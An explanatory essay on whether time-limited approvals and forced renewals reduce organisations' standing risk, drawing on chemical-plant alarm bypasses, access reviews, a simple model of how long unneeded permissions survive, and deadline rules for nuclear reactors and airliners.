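# Time-limited approvals and forced re-approval: do they reduce standing risk in organisations?

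## What time-limited approvals are meant to do

A time-limited approval is a permission with an end date or end condition, after which someone has to renew it or give it up. A standing permission, by contrast, stays in force until someone removes it. Organisations issue time-limited approvals when they want to keep a rule but cannot, or would rather not, follow it for a while. A factory runs for a few days without one of its alarms; a regulator lets a company depart from a requirement for a year; an IT department gives a contractor access to a server until the project ends. Some hospitals put end dates on treatment orders, and the same choice now arises for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Every permission or waiver in force adds to the organisation's standing risk, which is the total risk it carries at a given moment, and end dates are meant to keep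 that total down.

### A 72-hour bypass

Suppose a chemical plant fills a storage tank through a pipeline. When the liquid rises too high, a sensor near the top of the tank sets off an alarm in the control room, and an operator closes the valve. At 8 a.m. on a Monday, the sensor fails and the alarm sounds without stopping. A replacement will take three days to arrive. Plant rules forbid filling a tank without a working high-level alarm, but shutting the pipeline for three days would cost a great deal. The shift supervisor therefore asks for permission to bypass the alarm for 72 hours by cutting off its signal, and to keep filling the tank. The case then has five steps: the grant, operation under the waiver, the deadline, the renewal decision and the closure.

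At the grant, someone with the authority to approve the bypass does so before it happens. On the safety card *Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024), from the BFPA, a British trade association for hydraulic and pneumatic equipment, the worker promises to obtain authorisation before disabling or overriding safety equipment, including alarms. American employers that handle highly hazardous chemicals must also settle a list of points before they change a process. The list, which DOE (2004), the US Department of Energy, reprints in a handbook, includes the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, and the "necessary time period for the change". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which wrote the rule, says in guidance printed with *29 CFR § 1910.119* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) that these changes include changes to alarms. The supervisor's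 form therefore needs a duration as well as a reason. The length of time between an approval and its expiry or next review is the term, written T, and here T is 72 hours.

The signed form is a waiver, or exception, which is a recorded decision to let someone depart from a rule that still stands, so the tank next door still needs its alarm. In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) call these decisions "dispensations", which officials grant case by case without changing the existing rule. American agencies call them waivers, exceptions, exemptions, variances, licences or no-action letters, but Coglianese and his colleagues think the name matters less than the function. A waiver need not have an end date. The Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that advises those agencies on procedure, urges them in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2017) to announce how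 long each waiver lasts, "even if indefinite", so an agency could follow that advice and still grant only standing permissions.

The supervisor could also have asked for a waiver that ends when the new sensor works. This is called event-based expiry, because the permission ends when something happens, such as a task finishing or the system changing, whatever the date. It fits the job better than a round number of hours, but the event may never happen. If the supplier loses the order, the waiver stays in force. The waiver can combine both limits, ending when the sensor works or after 72 hours, whichever is sooner.

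While the plant operates under the waiver, it posts an operator beside the tank with a level gauge and a radio to make up for the missing alarm. This is a compensating measure, an extra safeguard that the plant must maintain until the waiver ends. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers says in *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018) that such measures should be "sufficient to address any risk gap created by the bypass". It also says that the person on watch should have clear instructions for immediate action in an emergency, and that any automatic device brought in at short notice should be tested before the bypass begins. For automatic shutdown systems, the international standard IEC 61511 ties the compensating measure to limits on operation, including limits on duration, in a clause quoted in a vendor's paper, Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time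 for a rethink?* An operator with a radio at four in the morning is seldom quite as good as a working alarm. That difference is the standing risk this waiver adds, and the plant bears it for as long as the bypass lasts.

If nobody acts by the deadline at eight on Thursday morning, the expiry default determines what happens. If the permission lapses, filling has to stop until someone signs a new waiver. If it continues, the date is little more than a reminder. The waiver may also lapse while the wire that silences the alarm is still in the cabinet, and then the plant is breaking its own rule, perhaps without anybody knowing. For interlocks (devices that stop equipment automatically) that operators must suppress during start-up, AIChE recommends a timer that returns the interlock to full operation after a set period, so the reset doesn't depend on anyone remembering. But on this tank a timer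 would only bring the noise back without repairing the sensor, so filling has to stop when the waiver lapses.

On Thursday the supplier reports that the part will not arrive until the following week, and the supervisor asks for another 72 hours. A renewal, or re-approval, is a fresh decision to let an expiring permission continue. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, another edition of the same guidance from the institute's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), calls for a new evaluation of bypass permits that extend over many hours, to check that conditions in and around the plant have not changed significantly. A contractor may have started welding nearby, the pipeline may be running faster than it was on Monday, or the operator with the radio may now have two tanks to watch. Somebody may also have fitted a spare sensor on Wednesday and forgotten to remove the bypass. The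 detection rate, d, is the probability that one review ends a permission that nobody needs any longer. IT departments do the same work in batches through access reviews, in which managers go through a list of people's rights in the company's systems and confirm or revoke each one.

Closure is the last step. A technician fits the new sensor, tests it and removes the bypass, and the control room is told. Under OSHA's guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations, procedures for managing change should also ensure that equipment and working methods return to their original or designed condition when a temporary change ends. Sometimes it is better to change the rule. The Administrative Conference of the United States advises an agency that has approved many similar waivers to consider revising the regulation. Similarly, a plant that has run safely without an alarm for years might remove it permanently,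 provided that it examines the removal as a permanent change. If an approval is renewed indefinitely, the original condition is never restored and the rule is never changed.

### Two separate claims

The case for putting a time limit on a waiver rests on two claims that people often conflate. The exposure claim is that a deadline shortens the time during which the organisation bears the extra risk. OSHA makes this claim in the guidance just cited, which warns that temporary changes "have caused a number of catastrophes over the years" and says employers should set and monitor a time limit because such changes otherwise tend to become permanent. The passage doesn't name or count the catastrophes, so the warning rests only on the regulator's experience. The fresh-look claim is that a forced renewal makes someone examine the permission again and notice what has changed. This is the reasoning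 behind the re-evaluation that CCPS recommends for long bypass permits.

The exposure claim can be true even when nobody reviews anything. The timer on the start-up interlock, for example, restores the safeguard whether or not anyone is paying attention. Lapsing permissions work the same way on a larger scale. A contractor who left in March does not apply to renew server access in June, so it disappears without anyone having judged it. The access ends because permissions lapse by default and people do not bother to renew what they no longer use. If permissions continue by default, the deadline achieves nothing unless a reviewer catches the case, and T and d together determine how long an unneeded permission lasts.

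The fresh-look claim can also be true when exposure stays the same. For example, the approver on Thursday might walk out to the tank, see the welding, and move the welders away before signing. The deadline may prompt somebody to call the supplier, but the bypass still lasts until the part arrives. The plant goes without an alarm for the same number of hours, but the remaining hours carry less risk. Anyone who measured only the duration of waivers would conclude that the renewal had been useless.

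Both claims can fail together. If the waiver continues by default and the approver signs whatever comes up, thirty 72-hour renewals add up to ninety days, and the record will look more diligent than it would for a single ninety-day waiver. The two aims can also conflict, because a shorter term ends unneeded permissions sooner but leaves the approver less time for each form. A plant with forty bypasses open, all still needed, has to make about thirteen renewal decisions a day on 72-hour terms and little more than one on 30-day terms.

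### Rubber-stamping and risk drift

Rubber-stamping means renewing a permission without examining whether it is still justified. According to AIChE, time pressure or complicated tasks can push the people who authorise bypass permits into a "seems OK to proceed" mind-set, which it associates with more frequent breakdowns in the process, though it gives no figures. If AIChE is right, a deadline can create the pressure that spoils the review, for example when a request reaches the approver at half past seven and the line is due to stop at eight.

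Risk drift is a different failure, which can happen even when people are diligent. The risk that an organisation accepts rises gradually, without any single decision to accept the higher level. On Monday the approver requires an operator beside the tank throughout every filling. By Thursday nothing has happened and the plant wants the operator elsewhere, so the approver, having read the log, agrees to a check every half hour. At the next renewal those checks have found nothing, and a check every two hours seems enough. Each approver compared the new arrangement with the previous one and saw a small difference, but none compared two-hourly checks with the alarm they had replaced. The quiet days were also poor evidence that the checks worked. If the level would run too high about once a year, three days will pass without trouble about 99 times in 100, however bad the checks are.

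The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of such a process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), and called it the "normalization of deviance". A historian in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) paraphrases this as anomalies coming, step by step, to count as normal. Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after NASA had for years accepted damage to booster seals and flown under formal waivers. Normalization of deviance is a change in what a group regards as normal, and it is a common cause of risk drift, which is a change in the level of risk the group accepts.

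Drift is a problem for the claim that renewal prompts a fresh look. Vaughan points out that a long run-up to an accident should help prevent it, because people have more chances to step in, yet NASA's experts kept explaining away the warning signs before the loss of Challenger and again before the loss of Columbia in 2003. A renewal is one such chance, but reviewers can also use it to declare the present arrangement acceptable again.

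### What kinds of evidence there are

Judging whether expiry rules work requires some idea of what would have happened without them. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which has advised agencies on how to learn from their own rules, says a study lacks internal validity if something other than the rule produced the result, and external validity if the result does not carry over to other places or times. In its example, industrial accidents decline after a new regulation, but the reason may be that firms changed their technology at about the same time. Studies of expiry rules are especially prone to this lack of internal validity. A company that introduces 72-hour limits after an accident will probably retrain its staff and replace its old sensors in the same year, and a company that adopts them unprompted was probably careful already.

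Accident inquiries give the fullest picture of how a permission stayed in force after the reasons for it had gone, because investigators can trace one waiver through each sign-off. But inquiries start from disasters, so they include no count of the waivers that people renewed just as casually without an accident. Investigators can also misread the evidence. Vaughan began studying the Challenger case because the official commission's report seemed to show that managers had knowingly broken rules. When she read the underlying documents in the National Archives, as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she saw that the commission had not understood the language NASA's managers used to talk about risk. In a later article, "Theorizing Disaster", Vaughan reports that she came to disagree with the commission on both the facts and their interpretation,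 and attributed the accident to mistake rather than misconduct. The distinction matters for expiry rules because penalties and stricter deadlines are a sensible response to people who dodge the rules, but much less useful when people follow every procedure and have lost sight of the original standard.

Audits cover ordinary cases, which inquiries leave out. An auditor can count expired waivers, late renewals and unrecorded bypasses. These counts measure how well an organisation keeps to its own scheme, but they seldom include a comparison with an organisation that has no scheme. Counting signatures also does not show whether approvers reviewed waivers carefully or rubber-stamped them, so a plant that renewed every waiver on time may have excellent approvers or very bad ones.

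Software systems provide much more data, because they log when each permission began, when someone last used it and when it ended. These logs are good evidence on exposure. When a software company changes an expiry rule on a known date, researchers can compare the periods before and after, and if only some users get the new rule, the rest serve as a comparison group. Researchers still need to rule out anything else that changed around the same time, and shorter-lived permissions don't necessarily mean fewer accidents or thefts.

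Laboratory studies mostly provide evidence about the fresh look that re-approval is meant to prompt. An experimenter can randomly assign people to review ten requests or a hundred, or to see a request with or without its history, so any consistent difference between the groups must come from the assignment. The results may not apply in real organisations, however, because volunteers judging invented requests have no production line waiting on them. People who know they are in an experiment may also behave differently for that reason alone, a problem raised at the conference about randomised studies in general.

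Clinical trials come nearest to a direct test, since a hospital can randomly assign patients or wards to orders that lapse or orders that continue, and then compare what happens to the patients. A similar trial with chemical plants would give different members of the public different levels of protection, an ethical objection noted at the conference. It would also take a very long time, because a plant may go decades without overfilling a tank, whereas a ward has enough infections in a few months to compare two rules.

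## How much exposure an expiry date removes

Arithmetic can show how much exposure expiry rules could remove and what that amount depends on, but not whether the rules work in practice. Suppose the contractor with server access finishes in March and nobody tells the IT department. Until somebody removes the access, the company carries a risk and gets nothing in return. This period is the permission's extra life. If the company never reviews access and nobody happens to notice, the extra life has no end.

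### The extra life of an unneeded permission

The model below is a simplification, and nobody has tested it against records of real permissions. Its parts are old, however, because engineers face the same problem with machines whose failures stay hidden until someone inspects them. It rests on four assumptions:

- Reviews come at regular intervals of T, and the need is equally likely to end at any point between two reviews.
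- Each review ends an unneeded permission with the same probability d, whatever happened at earlier reviews.
- Nothing except a review ends a permission.
- Reviewers never end a permission that somebody still needs.

On average, then, the need ends halfway through a term, and T/2 passes before the next review. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a work on inspection schedules, gives the same average for a hidden failure that is equally likely to occur at any moment between two checks. The review catches the unneeded permission with probability d. If the reviewer misses it, the permission runs for another full term, until a review that again has probability d of catching it. The chance of at least one miss is (1 − d), the chance of at least two is (1 − d)², and so on, and these chances add up to an average of (1 − d)/d misses. Each miss costs one more term, so

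extra life = T/2 + T(1 − d)/d = T(1/d − 1/2).

If reviewers catch every unneeded permission (d = 1), the extra life is half a term, or six months if the company reviews access once a year. If they catch half of the unneeded permissions at each review (d = 0.5), it is a term and a half. When d is small, the extra life is close to T/d, where T is the length of the term.

The assumption that needs end evenly through the term fails when needs are short. If a contractor needs the server for one day and the permission lasts a year, the permission goes unused for almost the whole year before the first review. In that extreme case the extra life is T/d, which is double the formula's figure when reviews are perfect and only slightly higher when they are poor.

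The formula requires a value for d, and few real ones are available. Groll (2025) reports that reviewers at a European company revoked 1.2% of the access rights they reviewed. Ten experts interviewed for *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 22.8% of rights in medium-sized and large organisations are excessive. Dividing 1.2% by 22.8% gives a d of 5.3%. This figure is only illustrative, because it combines one company's behaviour with guesses about companies in general and assumes that every revocation was correct.

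With yearly reviews and a d of 5.3%, an unneeded permission lasts about 18.5 years. The experts' estimates had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, and raising or lowering the excessive share by that much gives a range of 13 to 24 years. With quarterly reviews at the same d, an unneeded permission lasts about 4.6 years, which fits the company better because its review was quarterly.

| Term | Detection rate | Extra life |
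|---|---|---|
| One year | 100% | 0.5 years |
| One year | 75% | 0.8 years |
| One year | 5.3% | 18.5 years |
| Three months | 5.3% | 4.6 years |
| Three months | 1.3% | 18.9 years |

The 75% in the table is roughly what students achieved in an experiment by Baumer and colleagues, calculated from the averages they report. The students reviewed 160 invented rights, half of them unneeded, and had a document from which they could work out every answer. A manager without such a document is unlikely to match them. At yearly intervals, raising d from 5.3% to 75% would cut exposure by more than seventeen years per permission.

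### Reviewing more often, or reviewing better

Shortening the term may not reduce exposure, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose the company moves from yearly to quarterly reviews, and its managers, who now have four times as many decisions to make, catch only a quarter as many unneeded rights each time. The extra life is then 18.9 years, slightly longer than before.

More generally, reviewing k times as often breaks even when the new detection rate, d′, satisfies

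1/d′ = k/d − (k − 1)/2.

If a yearly review catches 5.3% of unneeded permissions, switching to quarterly reviews shortens the extra life as long as each one catches more than about 1.34%. When yearly reviews are better, the catch rate can fall by a smaller proportion before the benefit disappears. If a yearly review catches 80%, quarterly reviews have to catch about 29% each to match it. If they catch only 20%, the extra life rises from nine months to more than thirteen.

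How far d falls as reviews become more frequent is an empirical question. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on outside checks of AI companies' safety commitments, warns that overly frequent reviews may dilute quality, but offers no measurement in that passage. In a study of the automatic alerts that doctors see in electronic health records, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two ways attention might fail. People can be overloaded by too much work or too much complicated work, or desensitised by seeing the same alert too many times. A company can relieve overload by sharing the reviews among more managers. Desensitisation is harder to avoid, because with a shorter term the same manager sees the same request more often.

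Suppose instead that managers have a fixed number of hours a year for reviews, so that holding four reviews leaves a quarter of the time for each decision. If d is proportional to the time spent, moving to four reviews makes almost no difference. If a glance is enough to catch most cases, such as when the manager recognises the name of someone who has left, frequent quick reviews work better. But if the manager has to telephone somebody to check whether the right is still in use, a review too short for the call catches nothing, and a few long reviews are better. The experiment by Baumer and colleagues gives a little support to the idea that reviews need a minimum amount of time. Time taken had no significant correlation with decision quality across all 102 participants, but the six who finished in six minutes or less (the average was 22) made markedly worse decisions.

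### When the permission lapses unless someone asks

In the calculations so far, the permission continues unless a reviewer ends it. If the expiry default is that it lapses, an unneeded permission survives the deadline only if the holder asks to keep it and the approver agrees. Let a be the chance that a holder asks for something they no longer need, and p the chance that the approver says yes. Then

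d = 1 − a × p.

If one in five holders asks to renew a permission they no longer need, and the approver signs 95% of requests, d is 81%. With a yearly term, the extra life is then about nine months, even though the approver is rubber-stamping by most standards. Expiry helps less when renewal is too easy. If holders can request renewal with one click in a reminder e-mail and 90% do, d falls to 14.5% and the extra life grows to 6.4 years.

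The best evidence that such defaults matter comes from consumers. A subscription normally continues until the customer cancels it, but when a bank replaces the customer's payment card, the customer has to renew actively. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used data from a large card network and found that cancellation rates were much higher in months when cards were replaced than in other months, for all ten services they studied. They estimate that the obstacles to cancelling, whether inattention or effort, roughly double sellers' revenue on average from a given group of initial subscribers. Cards usually get replaced for reasons unrelated to the subscription, so the comparison is fairly clean. But subscribers pay with their own money, while an employee pays nothing to keep access to a server and may well ask for it just in case, so *a* is probably higher at work.

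The effect of an expiry rule also depends on whether a right lapses when the employee doesn't respond or when the reviewer doesn't. An employee's failure to respond is usually evidence about whether they need the right, but a manager's failure to respond because of illness is not. In Groll's data, reviewers left 3,461 of 71,464 decisions unmade, for reasons such as illness and technical trouble. If the company had let all of those rights lapse, and 22.8% of them were unneeded, the rule would have ended about 790 unneeded rights, raising d from about 5% to about 10%. It would also have cut off about 2,670 rights that people were using.

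A company can limit that damage by letting only doubtful access lapse. Under its *Access Review Procedure*, the software company GitLab asks the employee's manager to confirm any access that a reviewer has flagged or cannot verify. If the manager and the reviewer do not agree within seven days, GitLab removes the access. This rule does not remove unneeded access that no reviewer questioned.

With event-based expiry, if the end of a project only prompts a review, the company avoids the half-term wait for the first review. At yearly reviews with a d of 5.3%, this cuts the extra life from 18.5 years to 18. If the end of the project switches the access off, the extra life is zero, provided someone records that the project has ended.

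### The best length of term

Shorter terms take up reviewers' time, so the best term is a compromise. Let c be the cost of one review, m the rate at which needs end, and h the expected harm that one unneeded permission does per year. If needs last three years on average, m is one third per year. For each permission in use, reviews cost c/T a year. Each year there is also a chance m that the need ends, after which the company bears the harm h for the whole of the extra life, so the expected harm is m × h × T(1/d − 1/2) a year. Review costs fall as the term gets longer and the harm rises, and the sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

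best T = √[ c / (m h (1/d − 1/2)) ].

The same rule appears in reliability engineering. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) models a machine that can fail without anyone noticing, and inspectors who sometimes miss the failure. If failures occur at a constant rate and inspections take no time, the paper's inspection schedule reduces to the formula above, with the machine's failure in place of the end of the need.

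The hardest quantity to estimate is h. Malinowski (2021) analyses machines with hidden faults that do no damage until an outside hazard strikes. An unneeded permission is similar because it does no harm until somebody exploits it. On that view, h is the number of hazardous events a year, multiplied by the chance that each one does damage through this permission, multiplied by the loss. A company rarely knows any of these well, but the square root in the rule reduces the effect of errors in h. A company that underestimates h by a factor of four will choose a term twice as long as it should, and the sum of review costs and harm will be only 25% above the minimum.

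Suppose a review costs $5, an unneeded permission does $10 of expected harm a year, and needs last three years. If d is 50%, the best term is one year. If d is 5.3%, it is about three and a half months. Worse reviews should take place more often because each one achieves so little that the company needs many of them to limit the harm.

The conclusion depends on d staying the same as the term shrinks, which the previous calculations gave reason to doubt. It may be better to spend more on each review. At a d of 5.3%, a permission that nobody needs goes through nineteen reviews on average before someone ends it. The total cost, including those reviews, is about $67 a year for each permission in use. If a $20 review, in which the manager actually asks the holder, raised d to 50%, the best term would be two years and the total cost would be about $33.

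The formula gives equal terms because it assumes that needs end at a constant rate. Many do not. For example, a one-year project rarely finishes in its first month. In an example by Kaio and Osaki, a machine becomes more likely to fail as it ages, and the best schedule inspects it first after 123 units of time, then at gaps of 77, 70 and 67. The equivalent for a project would be a long first term and shorter renewals. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact method for any pattern of failures, but the extra precision may bring little benefit. In Kaio and Osaki's example, where inspections never miss a failure, three approximate schedules cost less than 0.5% more than the best one.

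The risk of ending permissions wrongly is a reason to set longer terms. The students in the experiment by Baumer and colleagues revoked, by my calculation from the averages, more than a tenth of the rights that employees needed. Kaio and Osaki also consider inspectors who sometimes condemn a working machine, and in their numerical example the best time for the first inspection gets later as that mistake becomes more common. The same reasoning favours longer terms wherever ending a permission by mistake does real damage, as it could if a hospital's treatment order lapsed.

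### How many permissions are in force

An organisation's standing risk depends on all of its permissions together. If their number is steady, a standard result in queueing theory gives it:

permissions in force = new grants per year × average life in years.

A permission's average life is the time people need it plus its extra life. A company that grants 1,000 permissions a year, each needed for three years on average, will have 3,000 in use at any time. With yearly reviews and a d of 75%, it will also have about 830 unneeded ones. With a d of 5.3%, it will eventually have 18,500 unneeded ones, more than six times as many as people are using. With no reviews, the number of unneeded permissions will grow by 1,000 a year indefinitely.

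The 18,500 unneeded permissions would take decades to build up. If 1,000 needs ended each year, a company with no reviews would have 10,000 unneeded permissions after ten years. A company with yearly reviews at a d of 5.3% would have about 7,500 after its tenth review, a quarter fewer.

When reviews are already good, people need most of the remaining permissions, and expiry rules can do little about those. If the company with a d of 75% moved from yearly to monthly reviews and d stayed the same, its total would fall from about 3,830 to 3,070. Granting a fifth fewer permissions would have the same effect without additional reviews.

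The stock formula is also a useful check on the 5.3%. Groll's reviewers revoked 1.2% of rights in a quarter, or nearly 5% a year. If reviews were the only way for a right to end and the total was steady, the average right would last about twenty years, longer than most people stay in a job. Some rights must therefore end in other ways, for example when the IT department closes a departing employee's account.

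Accounting for departures changes the result considerably. Suppose holders leave, on average, five years after their need ends, and the company always removes their access when they go. Without reviews, the extra life is five years. With a d of 5.3%, yearly reviews reduce it to about 3.9 years and quarterly reviews to about 2.4, removing roughly a fifth and about half of the exposure respectively. Permissions that belong to software or equipment have no leaving date, so the earlier figures are more accurate for them.

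### Why the oldest permissions matter most

So far h has been constant, but an old permission is often more dangerous than a new one. The software behind it may not have been updated, the people who knew why it existed may have moved on, and the plant around it may have changed. If the danger starts at zero when the need ends and rises in proportion to the time since, a permission that remains for ten years after the need ends does a hundred times as much expected harm as one that remains for one year, because it lasts ten times as long and is on average ten times as dangerous.

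Because reviews catch unneeded permissions at random, a few survive for a very long time. When d is 5.3% and reviews are yearly, the longest-lived tenth accounts for about a third of the total extra life. If the danger grows as just described, that tenth accounts for about 60% of the harm. The average extra life therefore understates the problem. A hard limit on the number of renewals, or on total age, would remove much of the harm while affecting few permissions.

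Some unneeded permissions are harder to spot than others. Imagine that half are obvious, with a d of 90%, and half are obscure, with a d of 10%. With yearly reviews, the obvious ones have an extra life of about seven months and the obscure ones nine and a half years, for an average of five years. Using the average d of 50% would give only a year and a half. After a few rounds of review, the obscure ones make up most of the unneeded permissions that remain, so a company that tested its reviewers on fresh cases would overestimate d. Measuring d on the permissions actually in force gives 18%, and putting that into the formula gives the correct five years.

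### Interactions and misuse

Adding up permissions one by one treats their risks as separate, but they often interact. In the tank example, a plant might bypass the high-level alarm while another waiver covers a faulty automatic shut-off valve. Each waiver may be tolerable alone because the other device still works, but together they leave only the operator to prevent an overflow. Forty waivers make 780 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so halving the number in force removes about three quarters of the pairs. Where combinations are the main danger, the model therefore understates the value of shorter terms. It also leaves out the benefit of checking the other waivers when renewing one, which might reveal a dangerous pair.

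The model also leaves out misuse within a valid term. A thief who steals a contractor's password on the second day of a 90-day permission may copy everything of value that afternoon, long before the permission expires. An expiry date protects against thieves who arrive after the permission ends and those who need a long time to do damage. The company has to limit what the permission allows and notice thefts to protect itself against a thief who acts quickly while the permission is valid.

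## Time limits on known defects in nuclear plants, airliners and process plants

The calculation for unneeded permissions depended on whether a reviewer noticed them. When a test finds a broken pump in a nuclear plant, the operators know about it and want it repaired, but they need a waiver to run without it until mechanics finish the repair. A deadline on that waiver therefore serves a different purpose from a deadline on a server account. It limits how long the organisation can put off the repair and sets what the organisation must give up if the repair is late. American regulators wrote deadlines of this kind for reactors and airliners decades ago, while refineries and chemical plants mostly write their own.

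### Reactors: repair it or shut down

The licence of an American nuclear plant includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that has to work while the reactor runs and set time limits for restoring any that fails. These limits are called completion times, formerly allowed outage times. For example, a typical plant has two emergency diesel generators per reactor to power the cooling pumps if the plant loses its connection to the grid. If one fails, the standard specifications give operators 72 hours to restore it. If they miss that deadline, they have six hours to stop the reactor and 36 hours, counted from the same moment, to bring it to a cold shutdown.

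The permission lapses at hour 72 without any manager having to decide, and a plant that keeps running after that breaks its licence. To get more time, the owner has to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to amend the licence or not to enforce the limit on that occasion.

The original completion times rested largely on engineers' judgement. Since the late 1990s, owners have been able to propose different ones with the help of a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often some combination of failures would damage the reactor's core. The agency's guidance on such proposals is the NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021). The central calculation is short:

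added probability of core damage = (F₁ − F₀) × t

Here F₀ is the expected number of core-damage accidents per year when the plant is in its normal state, F₁ is the same figure with the equipment out of service, and t is the length of the outage in years.

Suppose, using invented but realistic numbers, that F₀ is 2 in 100,000 a year and losing one diesel generator raises it to 6 in 100,000. The increase is 4 in 100,000 a year, and 72 hours is 3/365 of a year, so a 72-hour outage adds a probability of about 3.3 in ten million. A 14-day outage would add about 1.5 in a million. Under the NRC's guideline, an addition of less than one in a million per outage counts as small, so the plant's owner could make a case for a completion time of about nine days. A second guideline, ten times stricter, covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity early.

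A guideline for one outage does not limit the number of outages. Ten outages of nine days, each small by this measure, would add about 1 in 100,000 over a year, which is half the plant's normal risk. The NRC therefore also looks at the yearly increase, but that figure depends on the owner's estimate of how often the plant will use the longer time. The estimate can easily be too low, because plants take equipment out of service for planned maintenance as well as after failures, and a longer completion time lets them schedule longer jobs while the reactor is running.

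The formula also leaves out the risk of shutting down. A shutdown relies on cooling equipment, some of which may have failed. Suppose that shutting down and restarting without the generator adds a risk of 5 in ten million. Continuing to run adds about 1.1 in ten million a day, so stopping the reactor is more dangerous if the repair needs less than about four and a half more days. The NRC has softened some limits of this kind, and in 2006 it proposed risk-informed changes to certain conditions that force an urgent shutdown (NRC, 2006).

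### A deadline that moves with the state of the plant

A fixed 72-hour limit does not depend on what else is broken. Under an optional programme, owners can calculate a risk-informed completion time instead. The South Texas Project was the first plant to use the programme and got approval in July 2007, according to *Provide Risk Informed Extended Completion Times* by the Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), a joint body of reactor owners.

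The programme keeps the ordinary completion time, and a plant that finishes its repair within that time does not need to calculate anything. If the repair needs longer, the operators run the plant's risk model, accounting for all equipment out of service at that moment, and work out when the added probability of core damage will reach 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the guideline for a permanent change. Operators must consider compensating measures once the added probability passes 1 in a million. The completion time cannot exceed 30 days, whatever the model's result.

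In the diesel example, the calculation would allow 91 days, so the 30-day limit applies. If a cooling pump also fails on the fifth day, and the two faults together raise the yearly figure by 4 in 10,000, the deadline for the first fault moves from day 30 to between day 13 and day 14. The first five days have used about 0.5 in a million of the allowance, and the rest will last only 8.6 days at the higher rate.

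The drawback is that the owner runs the model and also gains if the result allows more time. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns nearly $1 million a day. The 30-day limit is useful because it doesn't depend on the model, so it caps the time that an error or a convenient assumption can add. In November 2016 the NRC told the task force that it had concerns about the programme and suspended approval of the version then in use, according to its evaluation of the replacement. Public meetings and a revised text followed. The agency finished its evaluation of a further revision in December 2023, and the TSTF (2024) reported an error in that revision's wording three months later.

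### Airliners: one extension, then ask the regulator

An airliner has to match its approved design, which in principle means that everything installed on it has to work. Airlines would have to cancel a great many flights if this rule had no exceptions. *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how exceptions are allowed. Each airline has a minimum equipment list (MEL), which names the items that may be out of order on a flight, the conditions that apply and the time allowed for repair. The airline bases its list on a master list for that type of aircraft, which it can only make stricter, and an FAA inspector approves the result. Apart from things that have no bearing on safety, anything missing from the airline's list must work before the aircraft takes off.

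Putting off a repair under the list is known as a deferral. The time allowed depends on the item's category:

| Category | Time allowed for repair | Extension the airline can grant itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | None |
| B | 3 days | One, of up to 3 days |
| C | 10 days | One, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | None |

For categories B, C and D, the day someone records the fault doesn't count. If a pilot logs a category B fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the airline has 86 hours, until the end of 29 January. It can extend this itself to the end of 1 February.

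During that time the aircraft flies under conditions that compensate for the defect. An aircraft whose distance-measuring equipment has failed may have to stay below 24,000 feet, for example. Some items require a mechanic to carry out a set procedure before the flight, such as securing a valve closed, and others require a procedure by the crew or the flight planners. The FAA refuses lists with vague conditions. An airline can't write that an item may be inoperative "unless required" by the regulations, and has to state when the regulations require the item.

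Once the time runs out, the aircraft is no longer airworthy, and the pilot and the dispatcher are both responsible for not letting it leave. The list applies only up to takeoff, so an overdue repair keeps an aircraft on the ground but never forces a crew to end a flight early. Crews deal with anything that fails in the air by following the flight manual. A parked airliner is already in a safer state, whereas a reactor has to go through a shutdown to reach one. The FAA can ground aircraft by default because doing so costs money but adds almost no danger.

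The extension rule makes each renewal harder to get than the one before. The airline can make the first extension under its own procedure and should tell its local FAA office within 24 hours. The FAA can withdraw this privilege if it sees abuse. The airline has to ask the FAA for a second extension, which can't be longer than the original interval. Further extensions are rare and involve the agency's safety divisions. In the tank example, renewals became easier to sign after each uneventful period.

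Airlines must also have a supervisor review the reason for any delay in repairing each deferred item, the length of the delay and the expected repair date, and count the deferred items on each aircraft. They also need a process for making sure that parts are available. These requirements address the usual reasons for an extension, a missing part or a missing mechanic. An approver who considers only whether the aircraft can safely fly for three more days does not address them.

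The FAA applies a similar idea to routine maintenance. An FAA notice limits short-term extensions of maintenance intervals to 10 percent, and never more than 500 flying hours. Airlines may not use extensions to fit the flight schedule or to make up for poor planning, or use them so often that the whole fleet ends up on a longer interval. The last condition guards against risk drift because it limits the combined effect of extensions that were each acceptable on their own.

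The FAA's guidance on equipment lists has no figures for how often airlines extend a deferral, or for whether extended items later cause problems in flight. The case for the scheme rests on its design and on the general safety of airline flying, which has many other causes. The FAA's offices should hear of each extension within a day, so they hold much of the data needed to study the effects. A useful study would compare later failures of the same system in aircraft with extended deferrals and in similar aircraft repaired on time.

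### Process plants: the employer sets the date

Refineries and chemical plants have no master list. The American rule on managing changes lets the employer set the length of a temporary change, so one plant may give an override 72 hours and another 90 days. Each plant also decides who can renew it and whether anything stops at the deadline. As Schneider Electric quotes it, the international standard for automatic shutdown systems requires operators to be told which procedures to follow before and during a bypass, and what to do before removing it.

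Two disasters come up again and again in discussions of temporary changes, and neither fits the usual moral very neatly.

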